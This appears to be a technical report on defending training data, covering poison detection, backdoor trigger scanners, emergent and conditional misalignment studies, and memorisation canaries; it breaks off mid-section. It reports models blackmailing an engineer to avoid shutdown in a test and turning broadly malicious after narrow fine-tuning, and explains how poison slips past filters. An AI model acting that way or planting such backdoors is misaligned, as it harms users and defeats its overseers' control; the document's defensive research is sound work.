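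No study has followed poison along the whole route, from a live web page through a crawler and filters into a deployed model. Graf and colleagues simulated the early stages, partly to avoid harming real websites, and Hu and colleagues placed poison directly in the corpus. A developer can fill some of the other gaps privately. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 16 chips about four and a half days, or roughly 1,700 chip-hours, compared with nearly 17 million for the example run. The developer could therefore repeat the experiment at several larger sizes, with its own filters and post-training, before committing to the full run.

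## Testing a dataset for poison

Before training, the developer can search the corpus for poison. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, the example's 20 trillion tokens come to 20 billion documents. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 of them, or one in 80 million. That number reliably planted a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, but their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying it to a model with 200 billion is an extrapolation.

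### Why the poison is hard to find

If 250 documents in a corpus are poisoned, reviewers who read a random fraction f of it will see at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)^250. For a 95% chance, f has to be about 1.2%, or 240 million documents. At one second each, one person would need more than seven years without a break, and would still have to recognise the poison on sight. Random samples helped the K2 Team find faults in its pipelines because a pipeline fault usually affects many documents.

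Software can scan every document, but it makes mistakes. A screen that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would flag 20 million of them. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, only one flag in 80,000 would be correct. Spending one minute on each flag would take about 330,000 hours, or 170 years of full-time work for one person. Cutting the false alarms to 250 would require a screen that wrongly flags only one clean document in 80 million.

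An imperfect screen can still defeat an attack. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, so removing 60% of the 250 poisoned documents might be enough. An attacker can respond by placing more poison, but if the screen catches 95% of it, the attacker must place 20 times as much to get the same amount through.

The table lists the main methods in the order a developer would normally use them. The full training run takes about 17 million chip-hours.

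| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost for the example corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and hashes | Files and their signed fingerprints | Files that have changed | About 22 hours on one processor core |
| Source ranking | A record of each document's origin | An order in which to search | Little, if the records exist |
| Deduplication | Full text | Groups of copies and near-copies | Usually part of the pipeline already |
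| Outlier detection | Text converted to numbers | A score for how unusual each document is | 8,000 chip-hours |
| Language-model judge | Full text and instructions | A verdict on each document | 390,000 chip-hours |
| Gradient tracing | Full text and examples of bad behaviour | A ranking by likely influence | 170,000 chip-hours |
| Small trial model | Full text | A model to search for backdoors | 330,000 chip-hours |

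These rough estimates assume 4 bytes per token, hashing at one gigabyte per second, and models with 0.3 billion parameters for outlier detection, 14 billion for judging and 4 billion for the trial run. The gradient figure is scaled up from a measured speed. All the methods together would add only about 5% to the cost of the run, so a large developer can afford them, but their accuracy is a bigger problem than their cost.

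### Provenance records and hashes

A hash check catches practically any change made to a file after someone has recorded its fingerprint. The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* recommends recording data changes in a signed ledger that users can add to but not edit. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the database.

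The curator of a published list of web addresses can attach a hash to each item, and the developer can discard any download that doesn't match. This blocks an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its content. Wikipedia has a different weakness in that it takes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can make edits just before one. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, and they suggest randomising the order of the snapshots or freezing edits long enough for review.

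An ordinary web crawl has no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies suggest accepting only material that many websites agree on, and they advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly to avoid using it until there are better systems for establishing trust. Few language-model developers could follow that advice. For example, web crawls supply 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters Graf and colleagues tested.

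The agencies base much of their advice on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They assign data-security work to each of the six life-cycle stages in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, beginning with threat modelling at the planning stage. They refer to SP 800-53 for general measures such as access controls, and to SP 800-88 for erasing old drives. These measures protect mainly against insiders and intruders, not against strangers who post poisoned data online.

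Later research undermines the agencies' suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data gave little protection, and Clarke and colleagues found cases in which it made the poison stronger.

### Ranking sources by who can edit them

A red team can search more efficiently if it starts with the documents that outsiders could most easily have altered. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. If the same share holds in the example corpus and all the poison arrived in comments, the team would need to search only 3.4% of the documents.

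| | Whole corpus | Pages with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20 billion | 680 million |
| Random sample for a 95% chance of including poison | 240 million | 8 million |
| False alarms at a 0.1% rate | 20 million | 680,000 |
| Chance that 10 million random documents include poison | 12% | 98% |

Both assumptions could be wrong. Filters may remove pages with comments more or less often than other pages, which would change their share of the final corpus. More importantly, the poison could come from a data vendor, an expired domain or an employee. If half of it came from elsewhere, the 98% would fall to 84%, and reviewers who looked only at pages with comments would never see that half. The team should therefore reserve part of its budget for checking sources it considers safe.

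Ranking also helps developers decide where not to look. Graf and colleagues examined automated advertisements, which, like comments, let outsiders place content on other people's pages, and found that their main content did not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract. They suggest removing comments during extraction or filtering them separately from the main text. A developer could also compare crawls from different dates and flag pages with new user comments.

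### Deduplication and outlier detection

Developers remove duplicates mainly to improve the model, but this should also expose an attacker who posts the same text many times. It made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test because their software compared whole documents. The planted text averaged only 37.5 words, so two pages could share a planted comment and otherwise be completely different. Comparing shorter passages would catch exact repeats, though not reworded ones. Treating repeated text as suspicious also conflicts with the agencies' idea of trusting what many sites repeat, since a large comment campaign can look like widespread agreement.

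Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training, which can remove poison by accident. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting eliminated the signal from unnatural text, such as poison meant to produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the claims planted to change the model's beliefs survived.

Outlier detection looks for documents that differ statistically from the rest. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) points out that several well-known detectors suit classifiers, where the poisoned examples share a false label and form a separate cluster. Web text has no labels and is full of harmless oddities such as product codes and broken tables.

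Poison detection has worked poorly on language data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text outlier detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned fine-tuning data. Most configurations caught nothing. The best missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean catching all the poison with no false alarms.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six data-filtering defences and found that poison can survive such filtering. One defence compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, using a cut-off set to give 5% false positives. That rate may be tolerable for a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but in the example corpus it would flag a billion clean documents.

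### Language-model judges

A language model can read each document and judge whether it looks malicious. Its accuracy depends heavily on how much it reasons before answering. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a study of training shared among many computers, a 14-billion-parameter judge checked answers supplied by other participants. For one type of attack, it missed almost 86% of the poisoned answers when it had to respond immediately, but only 3.75% when it reasoned step by step. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning per document in the example corpus would increase the judge's compute by at least half, to about 580,000 chip-hours.

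The lower miss rate is encouraging, but the judge was checking solutions to set problems, where irrelevant or malicious text is easier to spot than on a web page, which can contain almost anything. A miss rate also means little without a false-positive rate, because a judge that flagged every document would miss nothing.

Using two judges in sequence could make the number of flags manageable. Suppose each wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents it sees, and their mistakes are independent. The second judge would reduce 20 million false alarms to 20,000, which people could check in about 330 hours at one minute each. If each judge caught 90% of the poison it saw, the two together would catch about 200 of the 250 poisoned documents. Two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real numbers would be worse.

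Anthropic has run a large two-stage search, though for security incidents rather than poison. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. Its model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

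An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. A better judge would not have helped, because it would never have received those transcripts. Ranking sources carries the same risk of leaving out relevant material. The transcript search could also look for obvious clues, such as public web addresses, but a poisoned document may not contain any.

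*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Data from another model is a particular problem for judges that look only at content. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a student model that learned to classify handwritten digits although its training data included no digit images. The researchers concluded that filtering may be unable to stop such transmission "even in principle", because the information seems to lie in statistical patterns rather than in the visible content.

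### Tracing behaviour back to documents

Gradient methods compute a document's gradient, which is the list of adjustments that training on the document would make to a model's parameters. If this gradient resembles that of a harmful answer, training on the document probably makes such answers more likely.

Full gradients are as large as the model, so Reddy and colleagues compress them. At each layer they approximate the gradient with two vectors, u and v, which together take 64 numbers. The similarity between a training document a and a harmful answer b is

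s(a, b) = Σ (u_a · u_b)(v_a · v_b)

with the sum running over the selected layers. To save time, they use only the last four blocks of the network.

They tested the method on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Fine-tuning on the insecure code had made two models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They measured the AUC, which is how often a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. Guessing would give 0.5. The method's AUC was 0.604 for the Qwen model and 0.865 for the Mistral model.

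Even an AUC of 0.865 is too low for finding rare poison. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off with 0.1% false positives would catch about 6% of the poison, or 16 of the 250 documents. With an AUC of 0.604, it would catch about one. At the higher AUC, discarding the most suspicious fifth of the corpus would remove about 190 poisoned documents and leave 60. That might be few enough to stop a simple backdoor, but the developer would lose 4 trillion tokens.

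Discarding a fifth of the data is more practical in fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues used gradients to find and remove the 20% of a 939,343-example dataset that most resembled unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of an automated attack on their safeguards fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the 20% that a language-model judge rated worst changed the rates by at most two percentage points. The result shows that gradients can find harmful influences in innocent-looking data, but it doesn't establish whether they can find an attacker's work, because nobody had deliberately poisoned this dataset.

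*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a related method that picked out 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones with nearly 100% precision, while most other gradient methods did poorly. High precision is harder to achieve when poison is rarer. If a method catches every harmful example and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones, 98% of its flags would be correct in that dataset, but only about 0.001% would be correct in the example corpus with the same number of harmful documents.

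Researchers differ on whether gradient tracing is practical for large datasets. *Influcoder* (2026) describes the compute required as prohibitive for modern training datasets and proposes a model that imitates the rankings with less compute. *Concept Influence* (2026) found gradient methods more robust than simpler ones but substantially more compute-intensive. Reddy and colleagues processed their whole dataset in about an hour on eight H100 chips. At that speed, the example corpus would take roughly 170,000 chip-hours, about 1% of the training run, if its documents are of similar length.

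The test takes little compute because it uses a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Calculating every document's gradient in the planned model would take about as much compute as training it. The small model's rankings helped protect models from other families, but Reddy and colleagues found that gradients from one model don't always match another model's harmful answers.

The bigger obstacle to using gradient tracing before training is that the red team needs examples of the behaviour it wants to trace. It can write examples of an agent running a malicious command, but an attacker may have chosen a behaviour the team never thought of. Gradient tracing is therefore more useful after a trial model has misbehaved.

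### Searching a trial model for backdoors

A developer can train a small model on the corpus and test it for backdoors before training the large one. The trial has to include the whole corpus or all of a suspicious source, because a 1% random sample would contain only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents, too few to plant a backdoor. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the 680 million pages with comments would take about 11,000 chip-hours. The team should mix in ordinary data and give the model some post-training, since a backdoor may not appear without them.

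The next problem is finding an unknown trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training data. The scanner gets the model to reproduce training text, extracts suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention and make its output much less random, and often works even when part of it is missing.

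The scanner only has to run the model, not train it, and needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own tests on backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because so few clean models were tested, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The five misses matter more for a developer scanning one trial model, since a false alarm only means some extra investigation.

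Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It works less well when the backdoor makes a model write insecure code, because the code can differ each time.

Memorised poison can also be rare in a model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. Generating a few thousand texts takes little compute, but a team that didn't know about the obsession could easily overlook one mention of a popular book.

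A team that knows which behaviour it fears can try possible triggers directly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each configuration tested, they tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on some 150 prompts, then ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based search methods never found the real trigger, but found other text that broke the model's safeguards.

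A developer should expect worse results than these. The researchers had included the real trigger in the list they tested, and poison made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for most models. In one configuration, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so the ranking didn't help identify it. Testing every pair of the 24,000 tokens would take 24,000 times as many prompts as testing them one at a time. Some backdoors also respond to a topic rather than to particular words.

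Hughes and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require the trigger. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed by as much as 10% from a matching clean model's, while average scores on general tests stayed within about 2.5%. To make this comparison, a developer would need a second trial model trained on data it trusts.

Another approach is to examine the model's parameters without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small fine-tuned models. It worked on 12 of 14 backdoors when the attacker avoided changing the layers this method examines, and on 10 of 12 when the attacker tried to disguise those layers. It failed on both backdoors tested when the attacker had trained the model specifically to defeat it. That attack requires control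 of the training process, which an insider might have but someone who can only post text online does not.

A clean scan of a small trial model is limited evidence that the dataset is free of poison. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was far less successful in their smallest model than in their largest, so a trial model may fail to learn a backdoor that the full model would learn.

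### Measuring the screen with planted markers

The NSA and its partners call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and say that developers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work. A red team can produce that evidence by inserting harmless passages, each containing a unique code, into a copy of the raw data before the first filter. It then runs the whole pipeline and counts how many codes remain.

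Graf and colleagues' simulated comments are a good model for this test because they measured the losses at each filter. Rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% of the pages passed every filter.

Only 7.2% of pages that still had their original comments passed the filters, so the low pass rate for marked pages is weaker evidence of protection than it appears. The filters were removing most pages regardless of what the comments contained. A marker test therefore needs a control group of similar clean pages to show whether the pipeline detects suspicious text or simply discards a lot of data.

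The number of markers limits how precisely the test can measure the screen's catch rate. If the screen catches 285 of 300, the measured rate is 95%, and the true rate is probably between about 92% and 97%. At 95%, about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents would get through. Even if the screen catches all 300 markers, its true miss rate could be as high as 1%. The team should also run the screen on known clean documents to measure its false-positive rate. If that rate is 0.1%, 100,000 clean documents would produce about 100 flags, enough for a reasonable estimate.

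These figures apply only to poison that resembles the markers. Since rewriting removes gibberish but preserves many false claims, a test that used only gibberish would make the pipeline look much safer than it is. Each type of poison needs its own set of markers. The team should also repeat the test with markers written by someone who knows how the screen works. *Phantom Transfer* similarly distinguishes defenders who know only that an attack is possible from those who know its exact method and target.

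A judge that looks for malicious content should ignore a harmless marker, so the team has to test the judge with known poison in a sealed copy of the data that is never used in a real training run. To test a backdoor scanner, the team can give a trial model a harmless backdoor, such as switching to German after an invented word, and check whether the scanner lists that word.

The markers must not remain in the final corpus. *Winter Soldier* (2025) showed that planted text making up less than 0.005% of a dataset can teach a model a secret sequence that appears nowhere in the data. The red team should keep a list of every marker and search the approved corpus for all of them before letting the developer record the hashes.

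## Predicting misbehaviour from the training data

A dataset can make a model misbehave even when nobody has tampered with it. The clearest cases come from fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples with one narrow flaw can make a model deceptive or malicious on subjects the examples don't cover. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Researchers have begun trying to predict it from the data before training, with some success on small datasets.

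### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or called for AI to enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models, so a trial on a weak model could miss the problem.

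The same insecure code didn't produce broad misalignment in the original tests when the user in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent. They also found that training on insecure code produced broad misalignment in a pretrained model with no previous post-training.

A security reviewer could recognise insecure code, but other harmful datasets look harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. Its responses to unrelated questions were misaligned 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong answers, and more than 60% of the time after training on the most badly wrong ones.

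They then taught the model one false news fact at a time, which is closer to how developers update a model's knowledge. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets and a language-model judge at most 1.2%, although both caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. For 11 of 12 facts, the model became less misaligned when the data came from a coherent story in which the fact was true than when it came from a model instructed to assert the fact regardless.

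Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is a conflict between the model's output and what it still represents internally as true. In the datasets written under instruction, the strength of the surviving true belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96. A fact-checker would flag both versions of a false fact without showing which was worse. If the explanation is right, a true update that the model still represents as false could also do harm, and a fact-checker would approve it.

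Even lists of numbers can be risky training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how number sequences generated by a misaligned model can misalign another model trained on them, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

### Forecasting the effect of a fine-tuning dataset

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a prediction task. A forecaster receives a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and must estimate the probability that fine-tuning will make that failure meaningfully more common.

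Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one subject, such as financial advice that hides uncertainty. The researchers kept only examples that a safety monitor would not flag. Six datasets contain ordinary questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real post-training collections, and in some of these, flawed examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

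Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then asked them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would normally cause. They tested the forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets they had held back. The failure emerged in 22% of these 426 cases.

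Their best forecaster combines four signals, all available before the model trains on the dataset.

| Signal | How the forecaster obtains it |
|---|---|
| Base rate, α | How often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs on weaker models and other datasets |
| Push towards the failure, γ | An AI auditor samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 rows and writes a report, and a language model scores how coherently the data encourages the failure |
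| Breadth, B | The highest such score across all the failure modes |
| Susceptibility, b | How often the model picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning |

A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b))

The researchers fitted the weights w to 2,336 cases from the 12 weaker models. The regression relies almost entirely on B, which is the same for every failure mode in a dataset. The forecaster should therefore be better at recognising a generally harmful dataset than at identifying which failure it will cause.

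Chen and colleagues compared forecasters by AUROC, the same ranking measure as the AUC used for gradient tracing. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Frontier models that read 100 examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The four-signal forecaster scored 0.801. Models asked to predict their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

When GPT-5.6 Sol received the four signals in its prompt, it scored 0.785, so most of the improvement in ranking came from the signals. The regression mainly made the probabilities more accurate. The regression's Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.134, compared with 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Always predicting 22% would score about 0.173.

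The result is progress, but the forecasts aren't accurate enough to establish that a dataset is safe. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on both outcomes, a warning raises the probability of the failure from 22% to about 40%, and an all-clear lowers it to about 11%. A red team could use these forecasts to decide which datasets to try on a model first.

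Chen and colleagues also used the signals to find and remove individual rows. They started with 1,000 rows that had passed content moderation, taken from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, their filter led to the least added misalignment in all four models tested, though it tied with an ordinary classifier on one. Results were mixed when they compared the filter with deleting the same number of rows at random, so some of the benefit may have come from having less data.

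The benefit of filtering was also unclear in open-ended conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. GPT-4.1's misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full data, but the error bars overlapped. The forecaster had learned from multiple-choice results, which may be a poor guide to behaviour in long conversations.

### Forecasting from a model's internal activity

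A developer with access to a model's internal activity can try another kind of forecast. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran each training example through an untrained copy (one that had not yet learned from the dataset) and averaged the activity at each layer. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, to imitate the effect of training:

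new activity = original activity + α × average activity

Here α sets the strength of the addition. The method used about 20% as much computing time as fine-tuning. The researchers tested it on datasets they had designed to increase a model's preference for something the text never mentioned. Keyword searches and a language-model reader found nothing in these datasets.

| Target preference in Qwen3-14B | Before training | Forecast | After training |
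|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The panda forecast was close. The Reagan forecast got the direction right but greatly underestimated the change, and the New York forecast was wrong altogether. Wang and colleagues report the best result from a range of strengths, and a developer that didn't yet know the outcome would have no obvious way to choose among them. The datasets also consisted entirely of examples meant to instil the hidden preference, and the researchers acknowledge that mixing in normal data would make prediction harder.

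### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Flawed training examples are usually mixed with many good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a model trained on such a mixture can pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles the flawed data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time when told to write each answer as a Python string. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even in mixtures with up to 90% insecure code.

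The cue for misbehaviour can be a topic as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The result resembles a backdoor, although nobody deliberately planted a trigger.

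Later training on good data reduces the problem but may not remove it. GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. When the Python format was used, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that good examples of almost any kind brought misalignment close to zero. However, they averaged misalignment over a broad set of prompts, which could hide a small problem confined to one context.

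Red teams can predict to some extent which prompts will reveal the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 test prompts were to the centre of the flawed training data in the original model's internal activity. Closer prompts produced more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

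Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily to tasks of the same kind than to tasks on the same subject. If the flawed data consists of medical tutoring, for example, testers should try prompts that ask for tutoring in finance and sport, as well as other medical requests. They can prepare these prompts before training if they know which part of the data is suspicious.

### Pretraining text about AI

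Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, including stories about machines that turn on people. A model might learn from this writing how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

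| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. Adding text about misaligned AI made no difference on scenarios the text didn't cover. After post-training, the model trained on that text made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The benefit of the positive documents lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

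The filtering result is harder to interpret because the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including neutral discussion of AI. The improvement therefore doesn't show that frightening stories caused the misbehaviour.

The test also favours the positive documents. For each covered scenario, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents describing an AI that faced a similar choice and explaining why it behaved well. The other scenarios had no matching documents but used the same two-option format, so a model could learn which option an AI is supposed to choose without becoming safer in a long task with real tools. The researchers trained each version only once. The positive documents also lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

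In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They suspect that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

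Further training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI significantly reduced misalignment, though none of the stories were aimed at the blackmail test. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

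These results show that fictional portrayals can change behaviour, but they don't establish that science fiction caused the original blackmail, because nobody pretrained the model again without it. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter, and they don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents doesn't protect it from emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in how its work is scored during training. Tice and colleagues likewise found that their positive documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

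### From 1,000 rows to a corpus

Little of the forecasting work carries over directly to a pretraining corpus. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and the smallest share of flawed examples they added was 10%. In the example run, 10% of the corpus would be 2 trillion tokens. A realistic flaw would be far rarer, and the auditor would probably never see it. Sampling 200 documents from each source would help, but a flaw in 1% of a source's documents would appear in only about two of the sampled documents.

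Pretraining also starts from a model that knows nothing. The model has no beliefs for false data to contradict and no assistant character to corrupt, so the mechanism that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose can't operate at first, though it might once the model has learned the facts. The susceptibility signal and the method of Wang and colleagues both need an existing model, so a developer would have to use an earlier one and hope that the new model responds in the same way.

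Building a forecaster for pretraining would take a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster to the results of 154 fine-tuning runs. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 chip-hours, so 154 of them would take about 3.1 million, nearly a fifth of the compute for the example run.

Testing one specific worry directly would take far less compute. Four small models that differ only in the suspicious material would take about 80,000 chip-hours, or 0.5% of the example run. By the 6ND formula, each model would use about a thousandth of the example run's compute, so the result would still need checking at a larger scale.

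Conditional misalignment is the finding most likely to matter for a corpus, because flawed pretraining data is nearly always mixed with good data. Dubiński and colleagues found it even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data, though nobody has shown that it appears at the much lower shares typical of pretraining. The red team should therefore write test prompts that imitate the format and tasks of each doubtful source, and run them on early checkpoints that have had some post-training.

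Forecasting is more useful for data used late in training. Post-training sets are small enough for an auditor to sample properly, and by then the developer has a model to test. Late pretraining data also deserves extra attention, because Tice and colleagues found that adding positive documents only in the final 1% of training before post-training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the rates of misaligned choices were 15.2% with the late addition and 13.2% with documents added throughout. A developer could therefore try several versions of the late data on a saved checkpoint without repeating the whole run.

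## Finding private, secret and illegal material in a dataset

Sensitive material is a security risk because a model can memorise a password or a home address and repeat it to a stranger. Holding some of this material is a crime, even before training begins. A red team needs to look for passwords and access keys, personal data, confidential or classified documents, and child sexual abuse material. Knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks needs separate treatment, because a model can piece it together from many lawful documents.

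### Measuring memorisation

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attacks that extracted memorised text, including personal information, from ChatGPT. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen have also produced almost exact copies of training images.

Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that language models generate a passage that appears ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. Larger models also memorise more. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) found that, among open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of test passages that a model could complete word for word by about 19 percentage points. The researchers deliberately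 chose many repeated passages, so the increase for an ordinary corpus would be smaller.

A red team can measure memorisation by planting a canary, an invented secret that appears nowhere else. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 in *The Secret Sharer*. The team might add the words "the door code is" and six random digits to a copy of the corpus, then train a small model on it. It then calculates how strongly the model expects each of the million possible codes and ranks them. The result is the canary's exposure:

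exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

With a million possible codes, the first term is 19.9, so a planted code that ranks first has an exposure of 19.9. An attacker who tries codes in the model's order would get it on the first guess. If the code ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 10.0. If the model has learned nothing about the code, it will typically rank around 500,000th, with an exposure of 1.0. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

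For a 4-billion-parameter trial model and 20-token sentences, one of the example's chips could score all million codes in about seven minutes. An unplanted code has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching an exposure of 10, so the team should plant several. Planting some once, others 10 times and others 100 times would also show how many repetitions the model needs to memorize a code.

A 40-character access key has far too many possible values to rank, so the team can compare the planted key with a random sample instead. If the model assigns a higher probability to the planted key than to any of a million random ones, the planted key's exposure is very probably at least 18, but the test can't show how much higher it is.

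A small trial model will probably memorise less of the data than the 200-billion-parameter model. The developer could therefore leave a few meaningless canaries, but not the poison markers, in the final corpus and repeat the measurement on checkpoints of the full run.

### Passwords and access keys

Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, so a scanner can find them by pattern matching. For other keys, it can measure entropy, or how unpredictable a string's characters are:

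H = −Σ p log₂ p

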